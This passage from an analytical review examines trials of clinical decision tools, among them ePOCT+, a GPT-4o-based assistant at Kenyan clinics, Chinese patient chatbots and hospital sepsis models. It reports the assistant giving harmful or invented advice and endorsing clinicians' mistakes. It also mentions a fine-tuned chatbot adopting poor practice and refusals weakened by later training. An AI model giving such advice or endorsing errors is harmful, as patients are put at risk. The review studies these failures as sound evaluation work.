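Clinical failure meant that a child developed severe symptoms, had signs of pneumonia after three days, or was still ill after seven. The researchers had planned only to show that e-POCT was no worse, so its apparent advantage on this measure (37 failures against 65) calls for a little more caution than a planned result.

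The trial's details suggest that few treatment decisions depended on the CRP result. ALMANACH called for antibiotics in 330 children with non-severe pneumonia, which it identified mainly by their breathing rate. e-POCT used the CRP test to divide 439 children with a cough and fast breathing into two groups, and only ten had a result of 80 or more. A rule that withheld antibiotics from all 439 would have changed treatment for only those ten. But few doctors would have accepted such a rule without a test to support it, and the ten children may have needed the drug. Another 392 children with a cough didn't need the CRP test because their clinical signs were enough.

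The tests for severe illness had a similarly modest direct effect. The oximeter detected dangerously low oxygen in four children, and the haemoglobin test detected severe anaemia in 20. But staff using e-POCT also identified 55 children with severe malnutrition, compared with one for ALMANACH, and they did so with scales and a measuring tape.

The trial is good evidence that a guideline combined with measurements can work better than the guideline alone. We can conclude little from it about ordinary clinics, because the study's clinicians followed e-POCT almost without exception. Experts had also developed both tools carefully, so the trial compared the tools' content, not the methods used to design them.

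### The Tanzanian trial of ePOCT+

ePOCT+ kept the oximeter and the haemoglobin and CRP tests but dropped procalcitonin. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, tested it in 40 Tanzanian clinics, with the clinics' own staff. They randomised whole clinics rather than children, because a nurse who has learned from the tool can't forget it for the next patient. The trial covered 44,306 visits by 28,243 children.

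Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 23.2% of first visits for an illness in the ePOCT+ clinics and 70.1% in the others. The rate of clinical failure, meaning a child had not improved after a week or had an unplanned hospital admission, was 3.7% in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the other. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ group and eleven in the other.

The prescribing figures are "per protocol", meaning they include only visits where the clinician completed the record in the app. Staff at the ePOCT+ clinics did this about 76% of the time. When the researchers assumed that every child without a complete record had received an antibiotic, the difference shrank from 46 percentage points to 34.

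Clinicians also recorded their own prescriptions, and may have left a few out if they knew a mentor would look at the figures. In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, researchers sat in on consultations at some of the same clinics and saw slightly more antibiotics prescribed than the staff had recorded. Prescribing was still about half as common with ePOCT+ as without it. The observers' presence probably changed behaviour too, since staff used the tool in 95% of observed consultations.

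### Rwanda, and the extra hospital admissions

In *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) tested a Rwandan version of ePOCT+ in 32 health centres. Sixteen used it from the beginning, and the other sixteen gave usual care for five months before switching to it. The researchers chose the groups by geography rather than at random, to copy how a government would introduce the tool. The design allows two comparisons of ePOCT+ with usual care, one between the two groups in the first five months and one within the second group before and after it switched. It also allows a comparison within the first group over its ten months with the tool.

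In the per-protocol analysis, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 70.5% of children under usual care and 24.5% with the tool. When the usual-care group later switched to the tool, its rate fell to 27.5%. Staff completed the record in about 70% of cases. In an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every child whether or not the clinician used the tool, the rate was 80.0% in the usual-care group and 43.3% in the group assigned the tool, a difference of 36.7 percentage points.

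That analysis again assumed an antibiotic wherever the record was incomplete. This also raised the figure for the usual-care clinics, which had more incomplete records, so the assumption is less cautious than it looks. If clinicians had prescribed at the usual-care rate of 70.5% in all the incomplete cases, the fall would be about 35 percentage points, so the assumption makes little difference. Kulinkina and colleagues think the true effect is closer to the intention-to-treat figure than to the per-protocol one.

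The safety results were mixed. Recovery after a week was similar, but in the comparison between groups, clinicians using ePOCT+ referred 6.6% of children to hospital or overnight care, against 2.8% under usual care. Hospital admissions were also about twice as common with ePOCT+, including those two or more days after the visit (0.74% against 0.39%). The per-protocol analysis showed no statistically significant differences of this kind when the second group of clinics switched to ePOCT+. Kulinkina and colleagues therefore suggest that the first group may have had sicker patients to begin with, and they note that it had a higher rate of severe diagnoses.

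Their explanation fits the referrals well, because referrals did not rise when the second group switched. It fits the admissions less well, because they rose from 1.05% to 1.47% after the switch among all the children followed up in the second group, including those whose clinicians hadn't used the tool. The adjusted increase was barely statistically significant. Severe diagnoses rose from under 1% of visits to 12 or 13% with the tool, but this rise is hard to interpret because ePOCT+ itself leads clinicians to make more of them.

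More admissions could be a benefit if the tool finds very ill children whom staff used to send home. But the later admissions included some that no clinician had recommended, which one would expect if a few children had gone without an antibiotic they needed. Most of those children had recovered or improved within the week, and they did about equally well whether or not they received an antibiotic at the first visit. The randomised Tanzanian trial is more reassuring, with 57 admissions of this kind in the ePOCT+ group and 50 in the other. These admissions are so rare that neither study could rule out a small increase.

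About a quarter of the antibiotics that clinicians in Rwanda prescribed were ones the app had not suggested. Many clinicians had to enter the same patient's details in paper registers, insurance forms and sometimes a separate electronic record, which discouraged them from using the app. The designers had planned for weak internet connections, but they couldn't remove the other paperwork.

### Similar tools that changed little

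Other guideline software has often had much less effect than ePOCT+. *Electronic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Tillekeratne, De Soyza and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in Burkina Faso, developed in line with WHO's childhood guideline, that may have reduced unnecessary antibiotics but did not improve the overall correctness of prescriptions. Tools in Nigeria, Afghanistan and South Africa also reduced antibiotic prescribing less than ePOCT+ did, or not at all.

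The most informative comparison is TIMCI, a project that involved some of the same researchers. *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* (Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 66 Tanzanian clinics to an oximeter with a decision algorithm, an oximeter alone, or usual care. Staff used the algorithm in about 75% of visits, almost the same rate as in the ePOCT+ trial, but antibiotic prescribing did not fall significantly, and hospital admissions and deaths did not improve.

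A companion study of Kenya and Senegal by Langet, Faye and colleagues (2025), also titled *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, describes the TIMCI algorithm in Tanzania as "almost the same" as ePOCT+. But it notes that the ePOCT+ clinics were in different districts, measured prescribing differently, and had more training and mentoring, with more emphasis on antibiotics. Beynon and colleagues' description of the package also does not mention a CRP test.

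TIMCI's results show that a correct referral can achieve little by itself. In the clinics with both tools, staff recorded dangerously low oxygen in 93 children aged 2 months to 5 years and referred 46 of them. Nine reached a hospital and eight of those stayed, but the researchers found no record that any of the 46 received oxygen there. The specification was reasonable, but it relied on families being able to afford the journey and on hospitals having oxygen.

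### Which part did the work

The control clinics in the ePOCT+ trials also received tablets, technical support and refresher training on the guideline, so none of these can account for the difference. The trials tested everything else the ePOCT+ clinics received as one bundle: the decision trees, the blood tests, the oximeter, extra training, mentoring, and a dashboard that showed each clinic how its prescribing compared with others'. In Tanzania, mentors visited every two or three months and sent messages or called three or four times a month.

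Studies of smaller bundles offer some clues. The table uses intention-to-treat figures where they exist, since these are fairer to compare.

| Where | What clinics received | Change in antibiotic prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania (ePOCT+) | Algorithm, oximeter, CRP and haemoglobin tests, frequent mentoring | 34 points lower |
| Rwanda (ePOCT+) | The same kinds of parts | 37 points lower |
| Kenya and Senegal (TIMCI) | Algorithm and oximeter, some mentoring, no CRP test | 22 points lower, before and after |
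| Tanzania (TIMCI) | Nearly the same algorithm, oximeter, less mentoring | No significant change |
| Thailand and Myanmar | CRP test alone | No significant change |

The CRP test alone is unlikely to explain most of the fall in antibiotic prescribing. Hardman, Chareka and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, reviewed 23 studies from poorer countries and found that CRP tests by themselves reduced antibiotic use modestly in some places and not at all in others. The effect may also fade. According to the review *Implementation of C-Reactive Protein Point-of-Care Testing for Respiratory Tract Infections*, trials found reductions of 6.3 to 22% at first, but only 1.1 to 5% in follow-ups of a year or more. In Rwanda, prescribing stayed low for all ten months that the first group used ePOCT+, but the mentoring continued throughout.

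The decision trees can't be the whole explanation either, because a nearly identical set made no clear difference in the Tanzanian TIMCI clinics. Mentoring is the obvious remaining candidate for part of the explanation, and the dashboards directly targeted the outcome that the trials measured. But the TIMCI clinics also lacked other components, and prescribing in Kenya fell by 28 points without any CRP test, so no single missing component explains the pattern.

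Results also depend on local conditions. Tillekeratne and colleagues report that one package of tests, algorithm and training reduced antibiotic use among children in Burkina Faso from 57.5% to 40.6%, reduced it slightly in Ghana, and made no difference in Uganda. Antibiotic use also has less room to fall where it is already low. The rate was about 70% in Tanzania and Rwanda, but in a Latvian study, *Effect of Combination of Point-of-Care C-Reactive Protein Testing and General Practitioner Education*, only 29.3% of children received antibiotics, and CRP tests with training for doctors did not lower the rate significantly.

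The effect of expert involvement is the hardest to isolate, because every version of ePOCT+ had it. The field tests show that clinicians' experience changed the app, and having an emergency button is surely better than not having one. But no clinic used a version without those changes, so nobody knows how much they contributed to the results.

### Trials that could separate the parts

Kulinkina and colleagues plan to examine how much the algorithm, the CRP test and the mentoring each contributed. The existing trials can give only a tentative answer, because every ePOCT+ clinic had access to all three.

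A factorial trial could better separate the effects of the algorithm, the CRP test and the mentoring. Researchers would randomise each clinic separately to have or not have each part, which makes eight combinations. With 40 clinics, as in the Tanzanian trial, each combination would have only five clinics, but every part would still have 20 clinics with it and 20 without.

Such a trial could also test the central claim of system co-design, that the parts work better together than separately. Suppose the CRP test alone lowered prescribing by 5 points, the algorithm alone by 15, and the two together by 40. The combination would then account for

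$$40 - (5 + 15) = 20 \text{ points}$$

that neither part could produce alone. Measuring this extra effect takes many more clinics than measuring each part's average effect. It also requires a version of the algorithm that works without a CRP result, and rewriting those branches changes the algorithm as well as removing the test. A cheaper option would be to start with clinics that already use the whole bundle and randomly withdraw one part, such as the dashboard, from half of them.

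None of these designs would show whether it helped to bring in experts early. To test that, several teams would each have to build a tool from the same guideline, with the same tests, budget and hours of clinicians' time. Half the teams would work with the clinicians from the first meeting, and the other half would bring them in to correct a finished version. Researchers would then randomise clinics among the tools. One team of each kind wouldn't be enough, because one might just be more skilled than the other.

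## Clinic trials of language model assistants

ePOCT+ can only follow branches that somebody drew in advance. An assistant built on a language model can comment on any patient a clinician writes about, but nobody can list beforehand what it will advise. The best studied of these assistants is AI Consult, which the company Penda Health uses in its 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients there.

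Penda had tried fixed rules first. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that decision trees in the record system, along with other work to improve quality, raised adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But the trees covered only some common conditions, and clinicians still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and treating.

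### From a button to a background check

In the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, clinicians who wanted advice clicked a button, and OpenAI's GPT-4o commented on the notes so far. The model's instructions didn't include Kenyan guidelines. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that some clinicians said they lost confidence in it when it suggested drugs that weren't in the clinic's stock or protocol.

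Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specification for the second version, in January 2025. The model's instructions now included a summary of the relevant guidelines, details of what Penda's clinics could do, and sample cases for each of three alert levels. A green alert is a tick. A yellow alert is a bell that the clinician can choose whether to open. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician still makes the decision. This added material is part of the product's design, but it is a retrofit to GPT-4o because it is only text in the model's input.

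The hardest question was when to run the check. The team first tried running it when a clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually told the patient what would happen next, which was awkward to take back. The check now runs each time the clinician moves on from a field in the record, such as the diagnosis. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check on a half-written note, which produced another red alert. The engineers had to break that loop.

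The alert levels also took several attempts. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, trigger a red alert, because a clinician can't safely choose tests without them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first, but this produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule. The green tick was a late addition. Without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

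More problems appeared once clinicians were using the tool with patients. Staff who watched them work found that the tool had become slow because so many clinics were calling the model at once. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average wait under three seconds. The tool also recommended tests that the clinics didn't offer. And some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so drug warnings arrived too late. The design had relied on the domain assumption that clinicians write their notes during the visit. Penda coached its staff to do so, changing the operating environment rather than the software.

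### How advice can match the guidelines and still be harmful

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians were using the button. The doctors judged that the advice matched local guidelines in 99% of visits. They also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these reached the final record, wholly or in part.

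The doctors rated 115 responses as harmful but only 14 as failing to match the guidelines, so at least 101 of the harmful responses gave advice that the doctors had rated as matching the guidelines.

This is possible because the guideline question was about the response as a whole, with "mostly" counting as a match, while the harm question was about whether any part of the response could hurt the patient. The responses ran to several paragraphs, so one could recommend the right tests and follow-up but still include an unsuitable drug. Unsuitable drugs were the most common problem, with 54 cases.

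Another 37 harmful responses left out a serious possible diagnosis. Guidelines mostly explain how to manage a condition once somebody suspects it, so advice can faithfully follow a guideline for the wrong disease. In one case the doctors noted, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, which can be caused by a potentially fatal pregnancy outside the womb.

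The model also misread some of the notes it relied on. It took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although readings run lower in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. The doctors found invented or inaccurate content of this kind in 3.4% of responses.

The 7.8% figure is uncertain. The doctors considered 78 of the harmful responses minor and 37 major, and one reviewer supplied ten of the major ones. When the researchers reviewed the major cases again, they found that many were matters of judgement. Most involved the model endorsing or overlooking a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Penda checked the patients' later records and found no resulting harm. Penda's own team had also audited 100 responses soon after the launch and rated none as unsafe. If the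 true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding no harmful responses in a sample of that size would be about 1 in 3,000. Unless the tool had changed a great deal, the two sets of reviewers were using different standards.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Clinicians appeared to follow 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115) but only 22% of the helpful advice. The 22% is the share of visits in which the clinician removed or reduced the risk after reading the advice (118 of the 547 visits where the clinician's first notes raised a safety concern).

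Inertia may partly explain that difference. If the model approves a mistake that the clinician has already made, the clinician can follow the advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually calls for a change. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all visits, so inertia would raise the percentage for bad advice and lower the one for good advice. It can't explain every case, because at least one clinician prescribed an unsuitable antibiotic on the model's recommendation. But inertia and misplaced trust need different remedies, and the review can't separate the two.

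### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the second version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. The study by Korom and colleagues covers 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. The table gives the results for March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

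| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These are relative reductions, and the last column makes it possible to work out the error rates behind them. Preventing one treatment error in every 13.9 visits means a fall of about 7.2 percentage points. If 7.2 points is 12.7% of the original rate, then

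$$\text{original rate} \approx \frac{7.2}{0.127} \approx 57\%$$

so treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. By the panel's standard, nearly half the visits with AI Consult still contained a treatment error.

The panel was reading notes, though, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't record the answer would look careless to the panel. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where fuller notes would help most, so some of the gain is probably better record-keeping. When two doctors on the panel rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

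OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, chose the panel and supplied several authors. The random assignment and blind rating partly protect against bias, but an independent repeat was clearly desirable.

The most interesting result for a designer is the change over time. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, which could be chance. Penda had noticed that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved, so it appointed experienced users in each clinic to coach their colleagues. It also sent each clinician a personal score and ranking. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool. It stayed at about 40% among those without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Clinicians were also gaining experience, and the software had become faster, so coaching may not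 explain all of the improvement. But the model was the same throughout, and as with ePOCT+, how the clinics supported the software's use seems to have mattered a great deal.

Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. When called about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group said they were no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the call.

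### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers who didn't know which group a patient was in collected the information by phone, and a panel of family doctors judged each case.

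Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

The raw numbers give an odds ratio on the other side of 1:

$$\frac{102 / 4{,}591}{94 / 4{,}560} \approx 1.08$$

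Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the spread of patients across the clinics suggests how it could have happened. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without. The Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at places like Zimmerman, perhaps because the patients there are sicker, the AI Consult group starts at a disadvantage. Two invented clinics show the effect:

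| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 failures in 800 (3%) | 8 failures in 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 failure in 200 (0.5%) | 8 failures in 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 25 failures in 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 failures in 1,000 (1.6%) |

Patients do better with the tool in both clinics, but the combined figures make it look worse because most of its patients are at the clinic where failure is common. The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so one busy clinician with many failures can't dominate the result.

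The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics were in the same direction. It still isn't reliable evidence of a benefit. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and it was far too small to detect changes in rarer events. Thirty-one patients died or were hospitalized, 14 with AI Consult and 17 without, and the researchers estimated that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. If the tool caused one extra death in every 5,000 visits, the trial would have included about one, which nobody could have distinguished from chance. The independent reviewers linked none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the tool, which is reassuring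 about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones.

The notes also improved in a study that OpenAI did not run. Reviewers rated 2,000 visits, and with AI Consult the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the researchers found no clear difference in particular decisions, such as whether patients got the right antibiotics or whether clinicians started treatment for high blood pressure. This again suggests that part of the improvement was in the documentation rather than the care. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about four cents.

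### Between a better decision and a healthier patient

Even if the decisions really were better, most of them would make no difference to a patient's recovery within two weeks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, points out that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves. For example, a child with a cold will probably recover whether or not the clinician writes a good plan.

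For the rest, the tool prevents a treatment failure only if several things go right in turn. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients would have a treatment failure without the tool, 10 of them because of a clinician's mistake. The tool gives sound advice about eight of those 10, the clinician acts on it for four, and the new treatment works in time for two. Failures fall from 20 to 18, and a trial would need roughly 150,000 patients to detect that difference reliably. The numbers in this example are invented except for the starting rate of 2%, but it is hard to pick plausible ones that would halve the failures.

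Designers can influence how clinicians act on the advice. In the trial, reviewers examined 1,000 of the model's red-alert messages and considered 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. The 2024 review found a similar pattern with the older version. In 362 visits, clinicians carried on with a risky plan after the model had given them useful guidance.

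In the invented example, a clinic whose staff acted on all the sound advice would reduce failures to 16 instead of 18. That would double the benefit, but this trial would still have been too small to detect it. Forcing clinicians to comply would also make them follow bad advice, and the reviewers judged about 4% of the red-alert messages unsafe or inappropriate. A hard block makes sense for a rule that is nearly always right, but here one of the safeguards is that clinicians think before accepting an alert.

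Penda's reviewers thought that two deaths during the 2025 quality study might have been preventable, although they knew the outcomes when they reviewed the cases. One patient was a baby with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but this was early in the rollout, when alerts didn't always appear properly, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The software was still running in the background, hidden from the clinician, and had flagged that the patient's heart and lungs needed closer examination.

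The trial may also have understated what AI Consult can do. It included no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached and ranked clinicians during the quality study. It also started just four days after that study ended, at the same company, so some clinicians in the group without AI Consult may have been using it the week before and may have kept what they had learned. During the quality study, the share of visits in which the model's initial check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, so they were apparently learning to avoid red results.

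Patients' own reports are also a doubtful measure. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an unsuitable drug sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of patients who received only suitable ones. Patients who leave with an antibiotic may feel that they have been treated. If a clinician rightly withholds one, the patient may return in three days, still coughing, and the trial could count that visit as a treatment failure.

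### Two chatbots that patients helped to design

Penda designed AI Consult with its own staff. In China, an overlapping group of researchers also involved patients in building two chatbots, and tested both in large trials.

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes P&P Care, a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses and tests. Twelve patients, eight carers and 16 community health workers helped design it, swapping roles with the researchers. Researchers used existing chatbots while pretending to have trouble reading, and community members decided what a good conversation should look like. Older people said they didn't know how to begin and worried about giving the wrong information. Later, in a pilot in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, the network was so poor that only four people in ten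 finished a consultation. The engineers then cut the amount of data the chatbot sent and made parts of it work offline.

The trial's results cover 2,113 people in 11 provinces, all of whom used the co-designed chatbot. The researchers randomised only whether people first received short online lessons, mostly videos, on how to talk to it. Raters scored each conversation for how well the person understood their own health needs, and the average was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without.

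The trial therefore tests the lessons. It can't show whether community members made the chatbot better, because they helped design every version. It also can't show whether the chatbot is better than seeing a doctor, because it had no usual-care group. The researchers had ruled one out because doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded. They instead compared the chatbot with 110 recorded consultations. The chatbot scored higher, but the consultations involved different patients, and patients weren't randomly assigned to the chatbot or a doctor. The doctors also examined the patient in 39% of those visits, which a chatbot can't do.

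Even the result for the lessons is narrow. People who received the lessons rated their own understanding about the same as people who hadn't (3.79 and 3.72), and nobody measured whether health improved. The community members helped design the lessons, so the trial does show that one product of the co-design was useful. The team developed the lessons after early tests of the chatbot, and further tests confirmed that better software alone had not raised people's understanding enough.

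The other chatbot, PreA, interviews patients while they wait to see a hospital specialist and writes a report for the doctor. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. Patients used it alone, used it with a helper, or went straight to the doctor. Consultations took 3.14 minutes after patients had used it alone and 4.41 minutes without it. The patients had already spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so the saving was in the doctors' time. Doctors also rated PreA's reports far above the usual ones, but those gave only the patient's age and sex.

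This trial compares a co-designed chatbot with no chatbot, so again it doesn't test the value of co-design. Tao and colleagues report a separate experiment on that question, and conclude that co-design works better than collecting local data. They recorded 515 consultations in rural clinics and community health centres, and fine-tuned a copy of PreA on them. The original and the fine-tuned copy then interviewed 300 simulated patients, and experts rated the reports out of 5.

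| | Co-designed PreA | The same model, fine-tuned on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The differences are large, but the fine-tuned version was also co-designed. It was PreA with extra training on short and often poor consultations, and it followed that training where it conflicted with the co-designed instructions. It picked up the doctors' habits, including an unfriendly tone, and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases. This is evidence that local data can teach a model bad practice. It also fits the earlier finding that harmless maths training weakened a model's refusals, since in both cases later training undid earlier work. The comparison doesn't show what the patients and doctors contributed, because both versions were designed with their help.

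The simulated patients are another weakness. PreA's developers had already refined it on 300 profiles from the same set, and the same panel of experts had rated it during development. Simulations can also miss problems that arise with real people. The randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found that people who used language models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. Tests with simulated patients had not predicted this.

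A direct test of co-design would need a comparison chatbot that used the same model but followed instructions engineers had written alone from published guidelines. The hospitals in the PreA trial randomised more than 2,000 patients in under three months, so they could probably have included such a chatbot.

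## Hospital and screening systems observed in use

Most medical AI never goes through a trial like Penda's. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that 96.4% of AI medical devices in the United States received clearance without clinical trial evidence. Researchers can still study these products once hospitals are using them. They have done so with several systems for spotting sepsis, which different teams designed in very different ways.

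Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague, so many hospitals run software that reads patients' electronic records and alerts staff to those at risk.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells the record software that most large US hospitals use, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan later checked its scores against 38,455 stays at their own hospital. At the alert level they tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

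Staff were already treating many of the 843 patients. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one in every 38 patients it flagged.

Epic had reported that its sepsis model ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 76 to 83% of the time. A University of Michigan team measured 63%, where guessing would give 50%. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic took its cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore trained the model to find sepsis that staff had already recognized, although hospitals wanted software that would find it earlier.

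A later Michigan study tested this explanation. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 53% of the time when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An order for a test reflects what a doctor already thinks, and the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the team suspects some of the model's inputs contain this kind of information.

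An intensive care nurse might well have objected to that definition at a first meeting. But a careful statistician could have too, so the failure doesn't show that only clinicians could have prevented it.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that work had started in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out. The Michigan criticism therefore can't have prompted the revision, though it may have shaped it. Doctors from several large health organisations helped Epic choose a new definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Epic also switched to a more flexible model and let each hospital retrain it on its own past patients.

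*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently.

| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often it ranked patients correctly | 65–84% | 82–92% |
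| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Both versions scored the same patients in the same hospitals, so this comparison is much better evidence than one between two companies' products. It shows that a late revision can work well, since the share of alerts that were true roughly doubled. Epic made a deep revision, changing the definition the model learned from as well as the model itself.

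The comparison may slightly favor the new version. A patient counts as having a suspected infection if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders is more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't risen after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

The new version also depends on how quickly the hospital's laboratory returns results. Epic advises against relying on a score from a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70). Faster laboratory results might help the excluded patients more than a better algorithm would.

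The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a ten-day stay produces about 960 scores. Counting by patient treats one high score at any point before sepsis begins as a success, but staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one that sepsis followed within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same gap between patient-level and score-level results at another site. The new version ranked patients correctly 86% of the time but individual scores only 62% of the time, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make any single alert more accurate.

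### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from five years of records at three hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at one community hospital.

Doctors told the developers of TREWS that they wanted to confirm an alert at the bedside and distrusted warnings about patients who didn't yet look ill. The developers then made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which gives less early warning but lets doctors check the alerts. Clinicians could also adjust the sensitivity and the screen for their own patients, and in training sessions they could question the developers about their choices.

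The hospital turned off its old rule-based alert when it introduced TREWS. One physician had found the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. Nurses in the emergency department used TREWS to decide which patient a doctor should see next, and several users valued it as an extra check on a busy shift. Hardly any of them understood how the model worked, and this didn't seem to bother them.

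Across five hospitals and 469,419 visits, TREWS sent 31,591 sepsis alerts. Clinicians recorded an assessment of 89% of them, 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues put the usual response rate for such systems at 6 to 45%. TREWS's sensitivity was 82%, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed.

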